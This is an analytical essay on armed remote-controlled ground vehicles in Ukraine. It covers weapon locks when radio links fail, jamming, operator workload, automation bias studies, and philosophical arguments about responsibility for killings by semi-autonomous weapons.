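The lock should be fairly easy to build. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) describes how Ukrainian engineers bolt an ordinary machine gun to a motorized turret and add an electric trigger as the only mechanical change. The electronics could disable that trigger whenever new commands stop arriving, so a burst would end by itself if the link broke halfway through. But the vehicle's manufacturer may not have chosen the turret. Tencore, which has delivered more than 4,000 ground vehicles to Ukraine's forces, told Janes that the forces sometimes add their own weapon stations. Tencore's account of what its vehicle does without a signal wouldn't necessarily cover the gun.

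Semi-autonomous weapons attack only targets a person has selected. In the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense required designers to ensure that such weapons on uncrewed vehicles would not select and engage new targets by themselves when communications failed or degraded. The department left the sentence containing this requirement out of the 2023 version.

The change has less practical effect than it seems to, because a gun designed to choose its own targets when the link fails has an autonomous mode and so still needs senior approval if it is going to shoot at people. But engineers have lost a plain rule they could build and test against. Under the newer text, which lists jamming among the causes of "failure", designers should reduce unintended engagements to an acceptable level. The department explained that this does not mean "never engaging targets".

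The 2012 rule also had a gap, because it set no limit on how long a weapon could go on attacking a target that a person had already selected. For some weapons this is reasonable. According to Just Security, earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that explodes on its target, could pursue a selected target after losing the data link, but operators gave up control only for the final dive. Little changes during a dive, but a machine gun that stored its target for ten minutes would also have complied with the rule, and could have killed the wrong person.

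### How Ukraine uses its ground vehicles

Ukraine offers the best evidence because no other army has used so many of these vehicles under such heavy jamming. Rivero puts deliveries to front-line units at 2,000 in 2024 and 15,000 in 2025. In spring 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, announced a plan to acquire 25,000 in the first half of the year, though this figure does not show how many arrived. Euromaidan Press (2026) says the planned total is twice the number Ukraine bought in 2025. That doesn't quite match Rivero's figure, perhaps because one source counts purchases and the other deliveries.

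The number of missions grew quickly too. In April, Euromaidan Press' *No infantry* (2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's figure of more than 22,000 over three months. By August, the vehicles were carrying out over 25,000 in a single month, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Just Passed 25,000 Missions a Month*. These are Ukrainian official figures, and outsiders can't easily check them.

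Ukraine uses ground vehicles far more often for supply and evacuation than for attacks. Its defence ministry counts more than 203,000 supply and evacuation missions in 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Robotic Army Is Growing Fast*. In April a source in NC-13, a company of the 3rd Assault Brigade that specialises in armed ground vehicles, told AFP that the company had carried out more than 100 attacks in total (South China Morning Post). One hundred attacks would be about half a per cent of the missions Zelenskyy counted for three months, but the source gave only a minimum, and other units also attack with ground vehicles.

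There doesn't seem to be a public count of how often the links fail, which would best test the claim that humans always control the weapons. Links do fail on important missions. War on the Rocks reports that in March 2026 a Bizon vehicle travelled about 12 kilometres each way near Pokrovsk to fetch a wounded soldier. A drone hit the vehicle and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived. If one mission in a hundred had lost its link, there would have been 250 breaks in August alone. Losing the link to a vehicle carrying food or a stretcher mainly endangers the people waiting for it, but if the vehicle has a live gun, anyone nearby is also in danger.

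### Who fired

Almost everything the public knows about armed ground vehicles in this war comes from the units that used them or the companies that built them. Both have good reasons to publish their successes, so their accounts are better evidence of how soldiers operated the guns than of how much the guns achieved.

One of the better documented cases was in November 2025, north of Kostiantynivka in the Donetsk region. Ukraine's 5th Assault Brigade was at the front testing a vehicle armed with a heavy machine gun when the operator noticed a Russian MT-LB, a lightly armoured troop carrier, moving up to attack. Militarnyi's *5th Brigade’s UGV Shot Down a Russian MT-LB at Close Range* reports that the operator opened fire, and there is video of the encounter. DevDroid, which makes the vehicle, called it the first documented case of a ground robot destroying armour in combat. But razomua.media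 notes that the carrier kept moving for some time after the vehicle opened fire, and Trench Art judged only that the gun had "likely damaged" it. We can be fairly confident that a person saw the carrier and fired at it, but less confident that the gun destroyed it.

The 45-day defence of an intersection in 2025 is harder to check. Small Wars Journal's *The Little (Ukrainian) Robot that Could* (2026) repeats the story but relies on the same reporting, which goes back to the army corps' spokesperson. Ivan Khomenko's earlier account, which cites the unit's commander, describes the vehicle as working under "remote supervision". Read literally, that could mean the gun fired by itself while somebody watched. In the spokesperson's more detailed version, the operator received a signal and fired, which makes remote control much more likely. The defence also needed at least two working links, one to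 the drones that spotted the enemy and another to the gun.

The attack near Dobropillya that killed five Russian soldiers is probably the one that Ukraine's 33rd Assault Regiment described on its Telegram channel. According to the regiment's account, as reported by razomua.media, at least two Droid TW 12.7s, a bomber drone and an exploding drone attacked two occupied buildings. Noone's account includes three aerial drones instead of two and attributes the killing to operators who were controlling the machines. Neither account suggests that software chose the targets.

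Other claims have less evidence behind them. DevDroid said in March 2026 that soldiers operating a smaller Droid had helped to repel an assault, according to Khomenko in *Ukraine’s Machine-Gun Robot Takes on Russian Assault*. In April, Zelenskyy announced that drones and ground vehicles had captured a Russian position without infantry. Russia makes similar claims. Its 11th Airborne Assault Brigade reportedly blew up one ground vehicle at a Ukrainian position and then sent in another with an automatic grenade launcher, though Trench Art treats this only as a purported attack. Before 2022, Russia had used such machines in combat only in 2018, with the Uran series, and had otherwise shown them in scripted exercises (European Security & Defence's *Russian UGV developments influenced by Ukraine War* (2024)), which are a poor test of a radio link.

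In January 2026 three Russian soldiers surrendered to a ground vehicle near Lyman, in what the Lowy Institute describes as probably the first recorded surrender of its kind. Such a surrender works only if somebody is watching and can control the gun. If the link had failed while the three stood in the road with their hands up, a gun that stayed active and fired at upright, warm shapes could have killed them, whereas a locked gun would not have.

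Wherever these accounts identify who fired, the people involved say it was a human operator. The accounts contain less information about the radio link. The equipment list for a Droid includes Starlink, LTE and mesh radio, but it doesn't show which of them carried the command in a particular fight.

Ukraine has so far responded to jamming mainly by improving the radio link. Beskrestnov's remedies are relays, combinations of several channels, and modes in which the vehicle can continue by itself. RAND found in April 2026 that ground vehicles were still mostly operated remotely and that their autonomy tended to cover specific tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions that someone had already identified. The tracking software on the newer Zmiy Droid also automates a specific task.

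### Whether jamming forces armies to let the gun decide

Some defence analysts think this will not last. CSIS calls the link a "tether" and considers it the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems, because jamming, terrain or distance can make most of them useless. The link also requires a large crew. By CSIS's count, each small attack drone needs three to six people, including a commander who decides on the strike. CSIS argues that armies need machines that can find and identify a target and choose how to strike it without outside help. It warns that an army that waits too long will fall behind Russia, which is already learning from every engagement.

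The argument is strongest when the enemy knows how the gun works. An eleven-minute break is less than 2 per cent of a ten-hour night, but an enemy with a jammer can choose when it happens. The calculation for the villager at the crossroads also applies to soldiers, who could start well out of sight, switch on the jammer, and walk past the locked gun before the operator regained contact. This could be fatal for the company holding the front line a kilometre further on.

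Locking the gun therefore has a real disadvantage, but that doesn't mean the gun must choose its own targets. Much of the control lost to jamming is control over driving, which software can take over while the gun stays locked. A vehicle that can back out from behind a hill and find a signal again is much more useful than one that stops where it is. At the crossroads, an even simpler option is to control the vehicle through a cable. The vehicle stays parked for most of the night, so the cable wouldn't drag over rocks as it did in the Brave1 tests, although shellfire could still cut it. The commander could also cover the road with a second weapon that doesn't depend on the same link. These measures need people and equipment that a thinly held front may not have.

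Letting the gun take over when contact is lost also creates a danger that the argument tends to leave out. If jamming switches the gun to firing by itself, the enemy decides when human control ends. A Russian jammer could make a Ukrainian gun start shooting at everyone on a road, including villagers and retreating Ukrainian soldiers. The same jamming may also disrupt GPS, and a gun that relies on GPS to stay within its permitted area could then lose that limit as well as contact with its operator. A parked gun with a fixed arc of fire would be safer in this respect than one that roams.

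Computing is a further obstacle. RAND explains that a vehicle needs a lot of processing power to drive itself across a battlefield. Processing data on board makes the vehicle more expensive and complex, while processing it elsewhere brings back the vulnerable link. The added expense is a problem for an army that values these vehicles partly because it can afford to lose them. Small Wars Journal puts the price of the vehicle that held the intersection at $10,000 to $30,000. Better and cheaper chips will probably reduce this obstacle, so it is not a reliable long-term safeguard.

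As far as the public evidence shows, years of jamming have not led Ukraine to let its ground vehicles choose whom to shoot. But many of these vehicles rely on a commercial satellite service that works for now, and larger attacks will increase the pressure to allow it. If each of the 28 vehicles that Axe describes needed its own operator and link, the attackers had 28 connections to protect at once.

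Leaving a gun active after the radio link is lost is much easier to justify if it fires only at incoming drones. If the gun shoots at people, locking it when contact breaks is the only one of these settings that ensures a human decides whether to fire. An army that promises a human decision should accept that the gun can't fire while the link is down. An inspector could test the lock in an afternoon by switching off the radio and checking whether the gun still fires.

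## Whether the operator can exercise judgement

A gun that locks when the radio link fails still depends on the operator's judgement when the link works. Even if the link to the crossroads holds all night, with the operator receiving every picture and the gun responding to every command, the operator may be unable to judge who is on the road. The camera may show too little, another task may need the operator's attention, or the software may already have suggested an answer.

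### What the camera shows

A camera can show a wide area, or a distant object in detail, but not both at once. Suppose the thermal camera produces a picture 640 pixels wide. With a view 40 degrees across, the strip of ground it covers at a distance of 500 metres is

2 × 500 m × tan(20°) ≈ 364 m

wide. Each pixel then covers about 57 centimetres, so an adult is roughly three pixels tall and one pixel wide. The operator can notice that something warm is moving but can't tell a soldier from a villager.

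Zooming in to 5 degrees narrows the strip to about 44 metres and makes the same adult 25 pixels tall and seven wide. The operator can probably see that the person is pushing something, but a rifle barrel is still thinner than a pixel. The operator also sees only one seventy-second of the circle around the vehicle, so somebody could walk up another road unnoticed.

A sentry standing at the junction could also listen, call out and wait for an answer. A microphone and a loudspeaker can give the vehicle some of these abilities. Extra cameras would cover the other roads, but somebody would have to watch the picture from each one.

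Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, put 81 Australian officer cadets in a similar position. Each cadet played the gunner of a remote weapon 500 metres from a checkpoint, watched film clips of about 20 seconds, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. In each clip, a person eventually produced either a weapon or a harmless object. Fifty-four cadets saw clear clips and decided correctly 77.6 per cent of the time. The other 27 saw darker, blurred clips and decided correctly 69.4 per cent of the time.

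One result was much worse than these averages. When a person in military clothing held an oddly shaped camera and the screen showed a wrong AI label, the cadets' chance of deciding correctly was 32 per cent with a clear picture and 20 per cent with a blurred one, according to the paper's statistical model. They would therefore have shot about two-thirds of these people in the clear clips and four-fifths in the blurred ones. They did much better when the object was a phone, but with a blurred picture and a wrong label they would still have shot about a quarter of the women who held one, by the same model's estimate. The paper says the cadets tended to hesitate before firing, but these estimates suggest the opposite.

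Like the camera, a handcart on a thermal screen could cause trouble because it is unfamiliar and easy to mistake for something dangerous. The cadets also stayed confident when they were wrong, and they were more confident with the blurred clips than with the clear ones. An operator's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the picture is good enough. An army that sets a maximum range for firing at people should base it on tests of the vehicle's camera.

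### How many vehicles one person can handle

Armies would like one operator to look after several vehicles. Robotics researchers use a simple estimate of how many are possible, which they call *fan-out*. It divides the time a vehicle can safely be left alone by the time each intervention takes, and adds one. If a vehicle can be left for 60 seconds and each intervention takes 20 seconds, the operator can handle

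60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4 vehicles.

If each vehicle can run alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of help, one operator can handle four. After helping one vehicle, the operator has time to help the other three before the first needs attention again.

The fan-out estimate assumes that vehicles need help one at a time and that switching between them takes no time. If the operator needs ten seconds to work out what is happening on each new screen, an intervention takes 30 seconds and the estimate drops to three vehicles. An enemy attack is also likely to make several vehicles need help at once, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit for periods without an attack.

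The estimate is also for keeping vehicles running, and judging targets is harder to schedule. With four vehicles, each gets the operator's attention for 20 seconds out of every 80. Suppose the gun at the crossroads is one of the four, under supervised operation with a five-second warning. When the warning starts, there is a three-in-four chance that the operator is busy with another vehicle. The operator then has five seconds to drop that task, find the right screen, understand it and press the stop button. Under per-target approval the gun would wait, but a queue of requests gives the operator a strong reason to approve each one quickly.

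Soldier trials with robotic vehicles provide only rough guidance. The US Army's trial with robotic M113s had one control vehicle for every two robots, but a control vehicle can carry several soldiers, so there may have been less than one robot per soldier. The ratio of vehicles also doesn't show whether anybody had enough time to examine a target. DARPA plans to collect soldiers' opinions of its self-driving vehicles this December, which may reveal whether they felt overloaded. A count of the villagers the soldiers shot in the simulation would be better evidence, because the Australian cadets felt confident even when they were wrong.

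Better software could let one operator supervise more vehicles by making interventions rarer or shorter. The U.S. Army's *Army advances research in robotics, AI and autonomy* (2025) describes tools that line up a robot's video, position and other data so that soldiers can see when it departs from its plan and why. The announcement doesn't say how much time this saves. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* explains the hope behind such tools, which is that "in a perfect world" people would leave technical details to the machine and spend more time on choices such as whether an attack is lawful. But an army can just as easily use the saved time to have the operator supervise a fifth vehicle.

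Another response is to ask less of the operator. Deveraux (2026), in a monograph for the US Army War College, urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgement throughout the engagement process, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This would leave more decisions to people who have time to think, though the commander at dusk had time and still couldn't know who would be on the road.

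### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on bad advice, as when the operator approves the box around a villager. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the operator ignores the road with the trees because the software has marked nothing there. The paper also cites a review which found that people make more of these errors with a machine that is always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has seen the software be right many times in a row has little reason to check the next box carefully.

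The opposite failing is *algorithm aversion*, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgement.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, attribute the shootings partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in its system for telling friend from foe. They describe a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. The organisation's practice of defaulting to the automated settings made these failures worse.

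In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement.

Humans were in a position to stop the firing in both cases, so their presence was not enough. But the Patriot case is weaker evidence of a flaw in individual operators. If an army trains and orders its crews to rely on the automatic settings, a crew that does so is following its instructions. Kahn and colleagues make this distinction and would treat such a failure as the fault of senior officers. It also needs a different remedy, because teaching operators to be sceptical will do little good if they are ordered to trust the machine.

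### Experiments with the public

Experiments can show, within limits, how common these failings are, whereas accidents can't because nobody investigates the many occasions when an operator and a machine are both right. In the largest experiment, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed 9,000 members of the public, all adults, with a thousand each in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Britain. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either well tested or still in testing.

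People who knew least about AI changed their answer after its advice about 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, operators given a short introduction to AI might trust it more than operators taught nothing about it.

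However, changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often correct. Participants got only 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right on average, hardly better than chance, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The experiment is therefore better evidence of who defers to AI than of who defers to it too much.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a simulated drone mission with a non-military sample of 135 people. Participants saw a rapid series of pictures with symbols marking enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which symbol had been on one of the pictures and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in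 72.1 per cent of trials, but accuracy fell to 53.8 per cent when the robot disagreed.

This result is alarming because the instructions had reminded participants that errors could kill children. But the symbols had vanished by the time participants answered, whereas an operator at the crossroads can keep looking at the figure on the screen. Nobody told participants whether they or the robot had been right, either, so they couldn't discover that the robot was useless. That lack of feedback is more realistic, because the operator will never learn that the software was wrong if nobody goes out to check who was pushing the handcart.

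Experiments on other kinds of work suggest that results like these may exaggerate the problem for trained people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine relied on paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and an incentive to finish quickly. Where experts did tasks close to their real jobs, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. That is reassuring about a fresh, well-trained operator, but after five hours of tapping boxes on a screen in a cellar, the same operator may be more like the online workers.

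### Experiments with cadets and soldiers

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. In the easier rounds, where anyone who looked carefully could see the answer, the cadets adopted wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials with an AI adviser, including those where the advice was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. When the advice was wrong, the cadets adopted it in an estimated 8 per cent or so of trials, and the public in about 18 per cent.

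The cadets' training may explain the difference, although Kahn and colleagues don't claim to have proved it. The public took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, scoring 77 per cent in practice against the public's 52 per cent, though the estimates adjust for this.

The paper reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and treats this as evidence of algorithm aversion. That figure is probably too high, because it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with an answer that was already right, and keeping a right answer does not show aversion. The paper counts 1,592 trials. With 702 people, five easier rounds each and an AI adviser in four of the nine versions of the test, there would be about 1,560 easier rounds with an AI adviser in total.

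The Australian cadets also showed little sign of blind trust. In some clips, the screen labelled the person or object, correctly or incorrectly, as recognition software would. Such labels are usually meant to prevent mistakes, but Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that they had no significant effect on whether cadets made the right decision, with either clear or blurred pictures. Many cadets said they stopped trusting the labels after the first error. Software on a real weapon would presumably make fewer errors, so soldiers might trust it for longer. The experiment could also easily have missed a moderate effect, because only 27 cadets took part in the blurred round, where labels should matter most.

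*Black Box Warfare* has the largest military sample, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel across two experiments. Schneier (2026) reproduces its abstract in *AI for Military Support*. The experiments used a close replica of a real system that recommends targets, and found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, describes what appears to be the same study, which he carried out with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the software, but more detailed information removed the difference. He found no evidence of automation bias, but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

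The finding is a good reason to stop assuming that soldiers will obey any machine. But it compares trust in software with trust in human analysts, and soldiers may trust both too much. To find out whether soldiers catch mistakes, researchers would need to know how many of the wrong targets the soldiers approved. The extra detail in the explanations may have helped soldiers recognise good recommendations, which would be progress, but it could also have made bad ones more persuasive.

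The experiment is hard to reconcile with press reports that Israeli officers spent as little as 20 seconds approving each target from Lavender, a system that lists suspected fighters in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong, and that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders would accept. If so, commanders well above the operator again made the important judgement.

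The aircraft tests and the robot experiment are a poor match for per-target approval because participants gave their own answer before hearing the advice. Under per-target approval, the operator sees the software's box and label before forming any opinion, which probably makes independent judgement harder. An army could copy the experiments by hiding the label until the operator has recorded what the object looks like. This would add a few seconds per target and leave a record of what the operator saw.

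### What approval can and cannot catch

Even modest automation bias matters when there are many targets. Suppose the software proposes 200 targets and 20 of them are wrong. A reviewer who catches 30 per cent of the errors rejects six and lets 14 through. If the reviewer approves all the correct targets, the army attacks 194 targets, of which about 7 per cent are wrong, compared with 10 per cent without review. The review is well worth having because it prevents six wrongful attacks, but the army could still truthfully say that a human approved each of the other 14.

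The 30 per cent catch rate is an assumption, and real reviewers could do much better or worse. One who caught 90 per cent would let two errors through. A second reviewer who also caught 30 per cent would reduce the 14 missed errors to about ten, provided they worked independently. A reviewer who can see that a colleague has already approved the target may check less carefully.

An outsider can't work out the catch rate from the number of rejections. The reviewer in the example rejected six targets out of 200, or 3 per cent, but somebody who rejected six good targets and approved all 20 bad ones would have the same record. To measure the catch rate, the army would need to slip known false targets into the queue during training and count how many the reviewer rejects. It should run this test at the pace of real operations, since critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI targeting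 may move faster than people can check it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

Approval also can't correct for options the software leaves out. War on the Rocks distinguishes this problem from automation bias, in which a person gives too much weight to one of the visible options. An officer may carefully review 200 proposed targets without learning that the software left out a safer way to stop the same enemy unit.

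Improving the software may save more lives than improving the review. If only four of the 200 proposals were wrong and the reviewer caught none of them, four errors would get through instead of 14. The villagers would be safer, although the human approval would be worthless. This is a problem for anyone who defends human control only because it prevents mistakes.

### Humans shoot the wrong people too

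Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that a person may be the weaker part of the system. Heller (2023) contends that critics of these weapons imagine an ideal soldier who perceives the world accurately and understands it rationally. Real soldiers are frightened, tired and sometimes angry. Deptula, in *An operational perspective on the ethics of the use of autonomous weapons*, argues that these weapons can make the use of force more ethical if they are designed responsibly and subject to suitable control measures. Deptula also wants experienced operators who know the law of armed conflict to use them, so even this argument relies on human judgement at some stage.

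Ray Ramos describes making such a mistake in *We Shot the Wrong People* (October 2026). In August 2009, he was leading a US Army Ranger platoon in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. The platoon was twenty hours into a firefight, and radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised them to fire, and they hit their own side. A bullet wounded one Ranger, and a ricochet nearly blinded another.

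Ramos had good information by the standards of ground combat, and people he trusted had looked at the target directly. He thinks that software which combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. Yet he concludes that letting a machine make the lethal decision, rather than inform it, would be a mistake. In his view, autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean or in structured airspace, where little confuses the sensors. In close combat on the ground, soldiers have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road could be playing, hurt, hiding or planting a bomb. AI calculates probabilities from pixels, he argues, and more data or computing power will not turn this into judgement.

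His own case only partly supports this conclusion. It is good evidence for having a machine that can warn of possible mistakes, since all his sources agreed and a warning that Rangers might be at that location would have given him a reason to pause. But it is not evidence that humans judge better, because human judgement failed. He could have trusted his men's reports for much the same reasons that an operator trusts a label on a screen.

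The claim that AI *cannot* do the job is a separate argument, and it depends partly on what the job is. If the aim is to avoid shooting the wrong people, a system that only calculates probabilities could still make fewer mistakes than a platoon leader after twenty hours of fighting. Whether it does has to be tested, and the answer may change as the software improves. His point about intention is stronger, because even perfect recognition of a rifle would not show whether the man holding it is about to surrender. It is also difficult to build a test that covers all the ways frightened people behave.

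His division between safe and unsafe environments is also too simple. The Patriot batteries and the Vincennes fired at aircraft, in the kind of setting where he thinks sensors work best. The sky contains fewer objects than a street, but misidentifying an aircraft can kill everyone on board.

The crossroads lies somewhere between Ramos's two settings. It is on the ground and civilians use it, so his reasons for wanting a human apply. But the operator is seven kilometres away and sees a figure 25 pixels tall. A soldier standing nearby could read a face, hear a voice or notice a limp. Ramos's case for human judgement rests on these cues, and most of them don't reach the operator's tablet. His argument therefore supports sending better pictures, or letting people come closer before anyone may fire, at least as much as it supports keeping a human at the trigger.

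His advice fits a system where the operator decides to fire and the software can only block the shot. If each misidentified one villager in five as a target, and their mistakes were independent, the gun would fire at only one villager in 25. But their mistakes wouldn't be independent, because both rely on the same camera. A blurred handcart that looks like a weapon to the operator may well look like one to the software.

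## Responsibility and dignity as reasons for a human decision

Two moral arguments for human control depend little on whether people or software make fewer mistakes. One is that somebody must be able to answer for every killing. The other is that a machine that cannot understand what it is doing should not decide to kill a person.

### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Killer Robots* (2007), imagines an aircraft run by advanced AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It makes no error. It knows they want to surrender and attacks anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, but it is unclear whom a court should try when there is no pilot. Sparrow argues as follows:

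1. An army fights justly only if somebody can fairly take the blame for the wrongful deaths it causes.
2. The programmers cannot fairly take it, because they could neither predict nor control what the machine chose.
3. The commander cannot fairly take it either, because the order to send the machine did not determine whom it attacked.
4. The machine cannot take it, because nobody can punish a machine.
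5. Armies should therefore not use such machines.

Sparrow bases the first step on respect for the enemy. He argues that to kill people without anyone answering for it is to treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why they died.

The third step is the most disputed. If an artillery shell lands off target, we blame the officer who ordered the shot, because that officer accepted the risk. Sparrow agrees that this is fair for unpredictable weapons. He thinks it becomes unfair once a machine really chooses its own targets, just as it would be unfair to blame parents for what their adult children do. He also argues that we could punish the machine only if it could suffer in a way that might move us to pity. A machine capable of that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person at risk.

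Unlike this aircraft, the gun at the crossroads has no reasons of its own, and Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day resembled other long-range weapons that may go astray. His remarks on anti-personnel mines fit the gun better. He writes that when an army lays mines, nobody takes responsibility for the decision about who gets killed. Nobody took that responsibility at ten past two either, although the commander can answer for putting the gun there. So when a weapon kills someone, a person can be to blame for the death even though nobody decided on it.

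The manager of Future Combat Systems, a US Army programme to build a largely robotic force, insisted that a human would approve any use of lethal force. Sparrow thought this would avoid the problem of responsibility for a time, but expected faster fighting and vulnerable radio links to push armies into dropping the requirement. He added that a version of the problem remains even when a human makes the final decision. If a fighter pilot relies on software to identify hostile aircraft and the software is wrong, it may be unfair to blame the pilot.

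### Standards, commanders and blank cheques

Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own choices but are too young to take the blame for them. In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reply that we know whom to blame when child soldiers kill. Joseph Kony and his adult lieutenants, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted and armed children, are responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a weapon to somebody who isn't competent to use it, and Simpson and Müller see no reason why giving one to a machine should be different.

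They prefer to assign blame as we do when a bridge collapses. If someone drives a 7-ton truck over a bridge marked for 5 tons, the driver is to blame. If the builders put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is to blame, and probably the inspector too. But nobody is to blame if the cause was a flood so rare that building for it would have been wasteful.

Governments would set a standard for how reliably a weapon must attack only combatants. Engineers would have to build the weapon to that standard, and commanders would have to use it only in approved conditions. If the standard allowed one attack on a civilian for every hundred on combatants, and the weapon met it, nobody would be to blame for the attack on the civilian. Simpson and Müller accept this "blameworthiness gap". Somebody might still owe compensation, much as a company may owe it for a drug's rare side effects even though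 it was right to sell the drug.

It would be wrong to let governments pick any standard they liked, so Simpson and Müller set two conditions. The weapon must put civilians at less risk than an all-human force would, and the risk must be as low as technology allows. They compare the weapon to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might burst, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they are better off if fewer of them are likely to drown.

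Comparing the gun with an all-human force is a rather lenient test, because an army with uncrewed vehicles can also keep the gun under remote control, which protects its soldiers equally well. If remote control would endanger fewer villagers, the second condition seems to forbid letting the gun fire by itself. If the software were safer, the same condition would favour the software. In either case, an army has to count the civilians it harms to apply the condition.

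Other critics of Sparrow use the military hierarchy to assign responsibility. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the chain of command already provides a way to do this. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a sufficiently senior person could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever the machines do. This partly answers Sparrow's complaint about unfairness, because that person has volunteered. But courts are supposed to punish people for what they did, and volunteering to take the blame doesn't make someone the one who chose the target. The main benefit would probably come before the weapons are used, since a person who had to sign such a promise would have a strong reason to ask for better tests.

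In law, *command responsibility* has a narrower meaning: commanders are criminally liable for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine fits machines badly because a machine cannot commit a crime. A prosecutor would do better to charge the commander over the order itself. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses other doctrines that the legal scholar Neha Jain has surveyed for the same purpose.

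### Moral crumple zones

Sparrow worries that nobody can fairly be blamed, but in practice somebody usually is. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame for an accident in an automated system can fall on a person who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

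One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and managers had ignored trouble with the filters for weeks.

Thirty years later, Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors and the autopilot had disconnected, leaving pilots who were used to monitoring it to fly the plane. News reports focused on their confusion, although Airbus already knew about the icing and had begun replacing the sensors. Without claiming that the operators in these cases did nothing wrong, Elish objects that the designers, managers and regulators who had shaped their choices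 got much less of the blame.

A third case is closer to supervised operation. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The local police chief soon suggested that the car was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that automatic braking was switched off.

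Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see that anything was wrong, and inquiries had found fault with the manufacturer before the public heard about the overdoses. Elish expects crumple zones to form mostly after sudden, highly publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have been able to act.

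A stop button puts an operator in that position. University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on ‘Moral Crumple Zones’* reports her view that talk of a "human in the loop" assures people that human judgement can always override the machine. A government that promises human control makes the same claim officially, and the promise shapes how people interpret a killing. If a human was in control and a villager died, the human seems to have made a mistake. An inquiry could find that the stop button worked and the operator did not press it, without examining who chose a five-second warning or gave one person four vehicles to watch.

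This can happen without anyone planning it, though some officials might find it convenient. An inquiry can guard against it by establishing what the operator could see and for how long before asking what the operator should have done.

### A villager dies at the crossroads

Suppose investigators find that the figure with the handcart was a villager fetching water, and that the gun was under remote control. The operator saw a pale shape pushing something, took it for a soldier and fired. An honest mistake would probably not lead to a conviction, because the war crime of attacking civilians requires intent, though lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The operator may still have broken the rule on precautions, for example by firing at 500 metres when it was possible to let the figure come closer. The army could discipline the operator for that.

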